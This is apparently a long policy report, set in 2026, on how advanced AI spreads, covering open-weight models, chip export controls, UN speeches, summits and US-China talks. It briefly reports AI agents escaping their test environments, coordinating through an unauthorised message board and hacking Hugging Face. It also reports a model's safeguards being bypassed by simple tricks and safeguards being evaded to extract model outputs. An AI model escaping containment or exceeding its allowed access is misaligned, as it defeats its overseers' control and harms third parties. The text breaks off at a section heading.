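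Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per parameter, holding the weights alone would take about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips. A criminal can rent that many, but few people have them at home. Smaller models take longer to catch up, but those that can run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

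### Who has the computing power

Of the AI computing power installed since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The amount added each quarter doubles every nine months. If each country's total grew at that rate, China would reach the current US level in a little over two years. These shares are based on where the chips are, but their users may be in another country, as when a company in Shanghai uses a data centre in Malaysia.

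Very few companies are at the frontier. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest score on Epoch AI's index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google close behind. All three are American. More companies can train somewhat weaker models. In Epoch AI's data from May, at least seven companies had a model within ten points of the best: the same three, Meta, and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

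The ability to train such models has therefore spread to more companies, but mostly within two countries. A government elsewhere can download or rent a model near the frontier, but would struggle to train its own.

### How capability gets out

Most of the documented spread has come from companies that chose to publish their models. The clearest case is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released after a delay. On 14 August 2026 the company had warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

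In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

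Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have found much the same. CAISI, which Fasano's team quotes, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Epoch AI tested it on the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of a security fix some time before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws, then built attacks that could steal passwords from anyone who merely loaded a web page. It did this for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

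Copying a model through its outputs is harder to observe. In 2025 OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. It also accused DeepSeek of using the models to grade answers and filter training data, Gizmodo reported. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo about the practice. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee, wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from, to collect models' answers on a large scale.

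The accusers have a stake in the accusation, since OpenAI loses customers to cheap copies and both committees already wanted tougher policy towards China. Their accounts are detailed enough that copying very likely happened, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how far behind their models would be without it.

There is no comparable public case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because a spy agency that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. Such access would have let them use the model, but not necessarily copy it. The best-documented theft concerns hardware. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer,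 of economic espionage for taking secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty for their part in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, or about half of what the smallest frontier training runs need. Claims about much larger numbers of chips are less certain. The Washington Times reported that in 2025 the House Select Committee on China claimed DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, including some that the United States bars companies from exporting to China.

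Chinese companies could also rent chips instead of smuggling them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still pay for time on one in another country. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had obtained the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The chips were Nvidia's most advanced at the time, and Nvidia could not have sold them to a buyer in China.

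### American export controls up to November 2026

The United States has tightened and loosened its export controls several times since it first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some closed models as well as chip exports, but the Trump administration has refused to enforce it since May 2025.

The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, began deciding licence applications for these sales case by case, after previously refusing nearly all of them. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and show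 that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers. They could ship no more than half as many chips to China as they sold in the United States.

Policy moved the other way on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect that was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions, according to BIS (2026). BIS also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that the White House took a close interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week earlier, and *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that three House committees had arranged to interview him.

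Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, or whose parent company is. The same applies to other countries under an American arms embargo.
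- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient's parent company is American and it meets certain conditions.
- Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- BIS formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

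"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company can rent around 760 of them at one site without triggering the requirement. That is plenty to run a frontier model, though too few to train one. BIS combines the totals for data centres that work together as a single system, but a company could still rent from several unconnected sites.

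BIS also suggests that some earlier rentals broke the law, though Morrison Foerster considers this contestable. If BIS acts on its view, it could punish data centres for rentals they had thought were legal.

The rule is better evidence for the forecast than an ordinary restriction on China because it also burdens friendly countries. The United States has designated Brazil and Thailand major non-NATO allies, and Singapore is a close military partner. But the rule's purpose is still to keep computing power from one rival, China. The same document dropped the government's only controls on exporting model weights, which is unlikely if its main worry was dangerous models reaching criminals. The rule also did not limit what American developers may publish.

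### Whether the controls slow China down

Chinese companies behave as though they are short of chips. They rent them abroad, and some appear to buy smuggled ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. China's 10% share of computing power is also consistent with export controls working, although the United States would probably have led without them.

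Supporters can also point to America's remaining lead in capability. In its full report on GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood estimated that China's best models were about seven months behind America's. He attributed Chinese progress largely to a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. If he is right, better enforcement could widen the gap.

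Sceptics can cite the short lag as evidence. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, but its models are only months ahead. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, wrote that open models let China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. The USCC's *Two Loops* argues that Chinese companies can partly make up for the shortage of computing power with data from factories, robots and laboratories that use their models.

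Chinese developers have also learned to train capable models with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi scored only two points lower, although it came out almost six months later. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi may have benefited from copying, but the gap in computing is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

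Both sides may be right about different things. A chip shortage may not weaken a company's best model if the company uses most of its chips to train it. The shortage could instead limit how many customers the company can serve, how many experiments it can run and how many AI agents it can deploy. Tests of the best models don't measure any of these limits. But the best model matters most for the spread of dangerous abilities, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. So far the controls have done much more to keep computing power concentrated than to stop dangerous models from spreading.

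### Chinese models in American companies

AI also spreads from China to the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published the results of an inquiry, begun in April, into the holiday rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three had adopted Chinese open-weight models, mostly for mundane work.

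Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

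Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. This makes the spread of open-weight models difficult to follow, because a company can download a model, modify it, give it a new name and build it into a product without leaving a record of a sale. The House Homeland Security Committee reached five main conclusions:

- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
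- They choose these models for their price, flexibility and nearly frontier-level performance, and no American open-weight model offers the same combination.
- Much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models.
- Beijing deliberately promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.
- The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss unsafe behaviour.

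The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which the House Intelligence Committee warned about in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees warn that removing the models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

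The comparison is only partly convincing. Huawei might have controlled its equipment through updates, but Alibaba can't switch off or alter a model that Airbnb runs on its own servers. The committees accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will be sent to China. Users could still face hidden flaws in a model or pressure over future versions. New licences already require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

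The inquiry is good evidence that Chinese models have spread into the American economy, but three companies are too few to show how far. It also reflects a dispute over market share at least as much as a fear of dangerous AI, and the same is true beyond the United States. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, concluded that worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models could change which countries depend on which others for technology.

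### What attackers have done with it

The best example of someone using AI to do harm they might not have managed before comes from South Korea. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into the systems of several banks and other lenders. Moon (2026) reports in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that South Korean regulators later confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the personal information of about 100,000 people.

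The American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions. The attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that looks for security weaknesses automatically, and had mainly used a DeepSeek model to direct it. The tools found flaws in websites and exploited them to reach the databases behind them. When asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers replied, "All of it." He also blamed the banks' poor security. The attacker got in mostly through systems for employees and loan brokers, which the banks had protected less well than their main ones.

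The attacker's skill is less certain than that answer suggests. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker had asked an AI tool to draft a CV for a university-educated security researcher aged 26, after first entering a date of birth that would make the person 19. The police had not confirmed the attacker's identity or whether more than one person was involved. If the CV was genuine, the attacker may have had some relevant training.

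The case also doesn't show that open weights were essential. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and ran sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anyone can pay to use DeepSeek's models online without downloading them. A company that hosts a model can at least cut off a customer it catches misusing it, but nobody seems to have done so in time in this case.

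South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the public that AI had made hacking easy even for people without special skills (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3% in eleven days, from 675.5 trillion to 655.4 trillion won (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Some of that money may have moved for reasons other than the attacks. The government's first response was domestic. Parliament summoned the heads of the banks, and regulators considered letting banks use outside AI services for defence.

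Other cases are weaker. Security specialists disclosed so many critical software flaws in October 2026 that some called the month "Black October". AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses the wave in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. But such exchanges suffered huge thefts long before AI could help, and no public evidence by then linked the suspected theft to a new kind of attacker. More disclosures could even be good news, since defenders also use AI to find flaws, as those with early access to Mythos did.

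These cases all concern computers. The proliferation argument is strongest in biology, but there is no publicly documented case of a small group using AI to carry out a biological or chemical attack that it could not otherwise have managed. The Korean attack confirms a milder version of the argument, in which an attacker gains skills from AI that are already common among specialists and uses them against poorly defended targets.

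### How much of "mass proliferation" has happened

Access to powerful models has spread widely. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can use a model that hacks nearly as well as one Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They can also remove any safeguards it has. Companies have built such models into ordinary products, and at least one attacker has probably used them to do work that previously required a specialist.

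The ability to produce these models has hardly spread. Three American companies lead, a few Chinese ones follow, and most of the chips are in one country. Nobody has shown that a state or a criminal group has stolen the weights of a frontier model. There is no publicly known case of terrorists using AI to cause mass casualties.

So far, powerful AI has spread mainly because a handful of large companies, most of them Chinese, decided to give their models away, not because training became cheap enough for small groups to build dangerous models themselves. Governments can't recall GLM-5.3, but they could still influence whether its successors are released the same way. For now, if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models, that would slow the spread more than any American chip rule has, so Washington has something specific to ask Beijing for.

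## What leaders say about AI at the United Nations and at summits

Governments will bargain over things like the release of powerful models only if AI matters enough to them. Nearly all of them say what matters to them each September in New York, at the General Debate of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly. Each member state gets a turn to speak, usually through its president, prime minister or foreign minister, and speakers choose their own subjects. In September 2026, 194 delegations spoke, and 128 of them raised AI.

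### How the count rose

The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave that figure when he closed the debate on 28 September. He said only five delegations had raised AI four years earlier. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a reprint of the UN's summary, adds that more delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights, though peace was still the most common topic.

The figure of five for 2022 is plausible. Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief*, a detailed review of that year's speeches, counts 91 countries that talked about digital issues but names only two that talked about AI. The Philippines wanted rules against turning AI into a weapon, and Rwanda thought AI could help with peacebuilding and counterterrorism. ChatGPT came out two months after those speeches, so Rahman's comparison starts just before public interest took off.

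Digital Watch counted 39 speeches in September 2023 that mentioned AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* repeats that figure and reports two mentions in 2017. The share of speakers who raised AI rose from under 3% in 2022 to about a fifth in 2023 and 66% in 2026. Different people made these counts and may have used different rules, but that could hardly explain such a large rise.

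AI's place in the ranking changed later than the raw count. UN staff analysed 178 speeches from 2023 and found that the top concerns were climate, development and peace (UN News, *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns*). Annalena Baerbock, president of the 2025 session, gave no count for AI in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025). She mentioned it among several side discussions and called the climate crisis the biggest security threat of the century. She is a Green politician, so some of the contrast with Rahman may reflect her own politics.

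Several incidents helped push AI up the agenda in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its account just as the Assembly opened. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the attention to such incidents and to warnings from company insiders. If that is the main reason, attention could fade in a year with few incidents. However, the count had already risen steeply by 2023, before anything similar had happened.

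The count also doesn't measure how much each delegation said about AI. A delegation is counted even if it gave AI a single sentence, and the average speech between 1970 and 2014 had 123 sentences, according to *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017). In 2023, 94 speakers mentioned digital technology, but the subject took up only 2.51% of all the words spoken, equivalent to about 23 seconds of a 15-minute speech, the Assembly's voluntary limit. AI's share was probably larger in 2026, but it may still have been small.

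### What the speeches were about

A delegation counts as having raised AI whether it asks for cheaper computing power or fears extinction. The table sorts the six speakers at the 2026 debate whose remarks on AI appeared in two news agency reports: the Associated Press's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) and Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (China Daily, 2026).

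| Speaker | What they said about AI | Closest subject |
|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | Machines must never make life-and-death decisions; the world needs "responsible pacing" of AI | Weapons; loss of control |
| Donald Trump, United States | America will encourage AI; people who say it will kill everyone were also wrong about the climate | Loss of control, which he dismissed |
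| Emmanuel Macron, France | Every region should have its own computing power and models; states should protect children and cooperate on AI in defence and cybersecurity | Development and access; weapons; misuse |
| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil | A handful of companies are racing without ethical limits, and governments must regulate them | Corporate power |
| Lee Jae Myung, South Korea | AI could deepen inequality; South Korea will set up a global AI hub | Development and access |
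| Alexander Stubb, Finland | Humans should stay "in the driver's seat", and cooperation is better than competing or slowing down | Loss of control |

None of these six speakers is reported to have warned that terrorists or criminals might get hold of powerful models. Macron and Lee wanted AI to spread to more countries. But six speakers are a small sample, and reporters tend to pick the most striking lines.

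A much larger consultation had similar results. Before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. In speeches in 2025, Turkey, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan also wanted to close gaps in AI capacity, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*. Turkey added that AI should not become a new tool of domination.

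This weakens the claim that AI proliferation will become central, at least if "central" means that states cooperate to limit it. A government with almost no advanced chips may see limits on the spread of AI as a way to keep its country poor. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dealt with a similar complaint by promising members access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement would probably need a comparable promise, but it would be harder to design because the same model can both tutor students and find flaws in a power grid's software.

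Fear of losing control of AI is less common but not new. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of transcripts from 2023, includes speeches about existential risk. Israel and the United Kingdom called for serious global action, while Malta was dismissive. In 2025 North Macedonia spoke of "incalculable risks for civilisation" and wanted the Assembly to make AI a priority.

Leaders can also change their emphasis quickly. Lee spoke mainly about inequality in September, but within weeks the attacks on South Korean banks led him to warn South Koreans about AI-assisted hacking.

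### Trump and Guterres

Guterres opened the debate on 22 September with his farewell address. He called for a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, and asked the countries that lead in AI to be more open with one another. Days earlier he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

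Less than an hour later, Trump told the Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He compared warnings about AI to a prediction that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. As Borenstein explains, the 2018 UN report he apparently had in mind said that the world was 12 years from exceeding an agreed limit on warming, not that everyone would die. Trump did promise to watch the technology closely and to keep America's lead "safely and responsibly", so he objected mostly to letting an international body decide what counts as safe.

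Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction movie and Trump had turned it into a non-issue. That is a fair criticism of Trump's speech but only partly fair to Guterres. Guterres's line about "killer robots" conflates weapons that armies choose to use with AI that escapes their control, but he also asked for oversight and slower development, both ordinary policy measures.

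Trump's speech supports the forecast in one respect. He spent part of a general address attacking the fear of AI, so he must think it is common enough to be worth attacking. But he plainly didn't share it, and his government's cooperation matters most.

American policy at the UN has also changed with the president. In March 2024, under Joe Biden, the United States drafted the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. By September 2025, under Trump, it opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, thought people had misread American scepticism and saw room for American leadership, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Trump's speech a year later suggests Gill was too hopeful,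 at least while Trump is in office.

### The Security Council takes up loss of control

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can impose obligations on every state. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. France, which held the presidency, justified the meeting on similar grounds, arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. The day before, Macron had said that every region should build its own models. The two positions are compatible only if the new models have good safeguards.

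A briefing binds nobody, but the proposals put to the Council give a fair idea of what states might agree on first. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what four guests asked for:

- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
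- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, common safety tests, and a notification system for serious incidents.
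- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents did when something went wrong.

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, probably because it would not stop anyone from building anything. Governments would also give up little by banning AI-designed biological weapons, since a treaty already prohibits such weapons. They would give up much more by accepting verification, because outsiders would have to learn something about a country's most advanced models.

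Delangue disagreed with the others about the greatest risk, which he said was the "asymmetry" between a few powerful companies and countries and everyone else. He recommended more open-source AI as a remedy. His company depends on open models, but it was also the one that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Many of the governments that put capacity-building first would prefer his view to a plan to keep the best models in a few hands.

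The United States and China can each veto any Council resolution, and their responses show that the Council is far from using its powers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", and the Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also describes the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

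### Four summits and their promises

Countries have signed declarations at the AI summits but taken on few obligations. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Getting both the United States and China to sign was a diplomatic achievement, but the declaration required only further discussion.

The most specific promises came from companies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company sets its own levels, and no government can punish a company for breaking its promise.

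At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI (Surasky, 2025, *The AI issue at the 80th UN General Debate*). Britain, which had started the series of summits, didn't sign it either. India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Surasky had expected India to promote AI as a means of development, and the summit did emphasize economic and social benefits.

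The summits' official names changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. This shift was probably hard to avoid as more countries joined, because most of them worry less about superintelligence than about being left out. The summits are decent evidence that AI in general has become a lasting subject of diplomacy, but not that loss of control has, because they moved away from that subject while AI was becoming more capable.

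### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

A 2025 General Assembly resolution set up two bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and is chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Like the UN's climate panel, it assesses evidence for governments. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind.

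The panel also shares Barnett's worry that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's findings. Governments don't have to act on the reports that the panel is required to produce.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of all 193 member states with companies, scientists and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a senior adviser who talked about adoption and economic growth. At a closed discussion later that month, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants considered the meeting the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI. Others found it abstract. States have committed to only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly will then have to decide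 whether to continue the Dialogue, and that decision will be a better test of whether interest in AI persists than another count of speeches.

### Rival clubs

While all states talk in the UN, the two leading AI powers are also gathering smaller groups. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation. It attracts members by offering access to technology, and Tanner and colleagues report no rules that would limit what members may build or release.

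The United States leads Pax Silica, a group concerned with secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It started in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration and grew to 24 members in June 2026, when ten joined, including Germany and the EU. Washington also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. In June 2026 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, invited the heads of leading AI companies to lunch with its leaders. It adopted a declaration on protecting children online, but the leaders' texts did not mention the group's earlier scheme for companies to report on AI risks.

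The two clubs fit the weakest of the three claims very well. Washington and Beijing are competing for partners, suppliers and customers, as they might over any technology that promised wealth and power. Neither club makes its members restrict dangerous models in return for chips or access. Such a requirement would be evidence for the claim about proliferation.

### A treaty with large exceptions

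The only legally binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its framework convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, under Biden, was among the first to sign. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain when a system violates their rights.

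Signing creates few duties until a state ratifies the convention, and the convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The convention also has large exceptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. It largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use, although a frontier model is most likely to escape control while its developer is training or testing it. States can apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. The convention may well protect people if an algorithm wrongly denies them a benefit, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

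### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning things nobody may build AI to do or let it do, whatever the benefit. The suggested red lines included bans on giving AI control over nuclear weapons and on letting it copy itself without human approval. Ressa announced the call at the UN, a year before the panel she now co-chairs reported on the Hugging Face attack.

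The call is not binding, and after Trump's speech a worldwide agreement by the deadline was very unlikely. Still, it is the closest of these initiatives to what the third claim predicts. Red lines would be easier to negotiate than a general framework, because states could accept one without accepting the rest. They would also need precise definitions, because a term like "copying itself" could describe a dangerous escape or a routine backup, and an inspector would have to tell the two apart.

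In January 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed tying the many initiatives together in a single framework, with annexes that governments could negotiate one by one. The framework would combine shared testing of frontier models with wider access to AI. This is a sensible trade for countries without frontier developers, but it offers the United States little it doesn't already have.

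### Are mentions cheap?

Sceptics can rightly say that most of the 128 delegations risk nothing by giving a speech. A country without a frontier AI company gives up nothing when it demands that such companies slow down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to two obstacles to the UN's ambitions: the United States and China are fierce rivals in AI, and private companies hold most of the capabilities. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told Borenstein that AI could be one of the UN's most meaningful tasks, but that the UN's power is limited. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, since leaders spoke about it for decades while emissions kept rising.

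Defenders of the count can answer that states rarely bargain over an issue before it is on the agenda. *What Drives the International Development Agenda?* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017), an analysis of General Debate speeches from 1970 to 2016, describes the speeches as valuable evidence of what governments want. It also says that agenda-setting at the UN significantly influences development work and its results. But governments can agree to build schools without trusting their rivals, so the finding may not apply to limits on a technology with military uses.

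Two Cold War proposals show how differently such talk can turn out. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed at the General Assembly that states should stop them from spreading. The Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed general and complete disarmament to the Assembly. It unanimously endorsed that goal too, but the superpowers kept building weapons.

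Both ideas had overwhelming support in speeches and votes. The Irish one succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union each came to believe they would be safer with fewer nuclear powers in the world. If AI follows the same pattern, the 128 speeches have made a bargain easier to propose, but whether one is reached will depend mainly on whether the United States and China each decide it is in their own interest. Trump rejected global control of AI on 22 September, yet he agreed to the incident channel with China that same month.

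## What the United States and China have agreed about advanced AI

Before Trump returned to office, American and Chinese officials had held only one formal meeting about AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the technology, and delegations met in Geneva six months later but issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. The clearest result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine, so the promise required little of them, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreements of 2026 cover much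 more of AI, and the two governments' accounts of them sometimes differ.

### Beijing, May 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the agreement in a television interview during the visit, and a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima described the subject of the talks as safety protocols. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, when its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's report of his remarks, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date or agenda for the dialogue.

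The same visit produced much more detailed arrangements for trade, including a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* notes that the board seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out the hardest subjects, including AI, advanced chips and export controls. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit as a success for workers, farmers and industry.

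Chinese specialists had asked for talks on AI before Trump arrived. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that in January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and that a month later the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. By July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. If each government thinks the other needs the talks more, neither will offer much to keep them going.

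Expectations for the autumn talks were low. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the governments to exchange technical practices on problems like cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and not to attempt anything like arms control. They wanted the talks to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and each delegation to include technical experts because the Geneva meeting had stalled.

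### Washington, September 2026

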